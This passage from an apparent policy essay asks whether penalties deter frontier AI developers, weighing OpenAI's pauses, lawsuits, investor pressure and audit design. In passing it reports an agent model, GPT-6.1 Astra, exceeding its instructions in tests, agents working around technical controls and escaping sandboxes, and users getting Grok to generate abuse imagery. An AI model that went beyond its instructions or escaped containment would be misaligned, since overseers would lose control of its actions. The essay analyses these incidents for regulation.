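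A court order or a much stricter law would be a bigger threat. Fifteen states had demanded answers two weeks before OpenAI announced its August pause, so the company had reason to expect legal trouble. Yet that same month it asked California to make SB 53 tougher, an odd request if it mainly feared penalties. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors.

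Reputation is a more plausible motive. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A pause can even serve as advertising. According to The Next Web, Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit objected that OpenAI gets to say its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

Concern about customers probably played a bigger part in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra than in the training pauses. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts doesn't want it to exceed its instructions, so a model that did so in tests might have sold badly or led to claims for damages. A car company has much the same reasons to delay a model with faulty brakes. These reasons explain the August pause less well, because it didn't affect the products already on sale.

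OpenAI also had to consider its investors. In late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose another public attack would cut that valuation by 1 percent (an invented figure), or $14 billion. A pause costing $300 million would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an attack by a little over two percentage points. Investors could therefore give the company a far stronger reason to be careful than any fine in force, though perhaps only until it has raised the money.

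The last explanation is that the companies believe their own warnings. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said highly capable agents could now work around technical controls. California's complaint quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation because the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, but concern for customers would explain it just as well.

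Comparing companies is of limited help in judging whether fear of fines drove the pauses. Meta is also subject to SB 53 and the AI Act, so it might have paused too if fines were the reason. But the FTC's October subpoenas and the EU's second round of questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that slowed down most visibly. Those two also had the best-known incidents, which gave them more reason to worry about their reputations and about the risk itself.

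On this evidence, concern about another public incident, whatever its reasons, explains the pauses better than the fines in force do. A company may also stop being cautious when a competitor pulls ahead. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

### Evidence that would show deterrence

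If penalties deter, some companies should change their conduct before the penalties take effect. The next test is New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already shows that laws can change what a company publishes. OpenAI released it three months before the EU could impose fines, and said it was meant to explain how the company's practices align with the EU's code of practice and California's law. But a new document is weak evidence of safer testing. Longer containment reviews, or releases delayed until a review was complete, would be better evidence.

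Researchers would also need a comparison group, because the July attack gave every developer a reason to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers covered by a new law lengthen their reviews from 20 days to 35, while similar developers outside it go from 20 to 30. The simplest estimate is that the law added five of the fifteen extra days. The law could have added more, because in an assurance game, developers outside it may have become careful in response to their rivals' caution. There are also so few frontier developers that one chief executive's change of mind could produce the entire five-day difference.

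Changes at companies that nobody has sued would be evidence of general deterrence, as with the water polluters. The four months between the attack and California's suit help separate the effects of the two. Developers learned in July that a weak sandbox is dangerous, but only in November that a state would sue over one. If Google, Meta and xAI tighten their containment soon after the suit, without a new incident to prompt them, the suit is the more likely cause. Anthropic's search of its own tests for intrusions isn't evidence of deterrence by the suit, because it came after the attack but before the suit.

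A developer faces the strongest pressure to cut a review short when a rival releases first. Completing the review anyway wouldn't prove that a penalty was responsible. Anthropic's six-week delay is voluntary, so if it lasts while competitors release stronger models, the reason would be Anthropic's caution or its other motives. Evidence of deterrence would be a developer that used to shorten its reviews whenever a rival got ahead and stopped once the law penalized doing so.

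Internal documents could provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. California's suit or the FTC's demands might make a frontier developer's files public, as lawsuits did with DuPont's. A memo comparing the cost of a delay with the expected penalty would show that managers do something like Becker's calculation. If they then kept the review because of the penalty, that would be direct evidence of deterrence. But careful managers may avoid writing such a memo because they know it could become evidence.

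### Signs that penalties are failing

The clearest sign that penalties have failed would be a company budgeting for fines on breaches it hasn't committed yet, for example in its plan for a product launch, because it would be treating them as a cost of doing business. Money set aside after someone sues the company is different, because that is ordinary accounting for a loss it may have to pay.

Another sign is a safety framework written so that the developer can hardly break it. OpenAI keeps two frameworks, and says that the older one includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. A developer could use such a division to keep its more demanding promises legally unenforceable. OpenAI's case is more complicated, because the newer, legal document is the one that covers loss of control, and the Midas Project accuses the company of breaking it. If OpenAI responds to the complaints by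 replacing firm promises with phrases such as "where appropriate" in the next versions, SB 53 will have led the company to reduce its legal risk without making anyone safer.

X, Elon Musk's social network, is an example from outside frontier safety. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess its service's risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, the AI chatbot built into the network. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to make at least 23,000 such images, and the Commission's investigation was still open in December. A regulator that only counted X's reports would not have noticed that they left out Grok.

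That is a good argument for checking the content of self-assessments as well as whether they exist. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that calls for this in AI, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

Developers might also move risky work into areas the law doesn't cover. If the AI Act doesn't apply during testing, a developer could keep a powerful model in "testing" for months while its own engineers use it every day. Regulators should be suspicious if the time between a model's first internal use and its release grows while the records of safety work stay the same length.

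Reported incidents can rise even when a law is reducing actual incidents. Suppose developers have 100 escapes a year and regulators hear of 20. A new law cuts escapes to 60 but leads to half of them being reported, so regulators now hear of 30. Reported escapes have risen by 50 percent although actual escapes have fallen by 40 percent. Reports can also fall while actual escapes rise, if developers stop looking for them. Random audits avoid much of this problem, because the share of audited releases with a skipped review doesn't depend on what developers choose to report.
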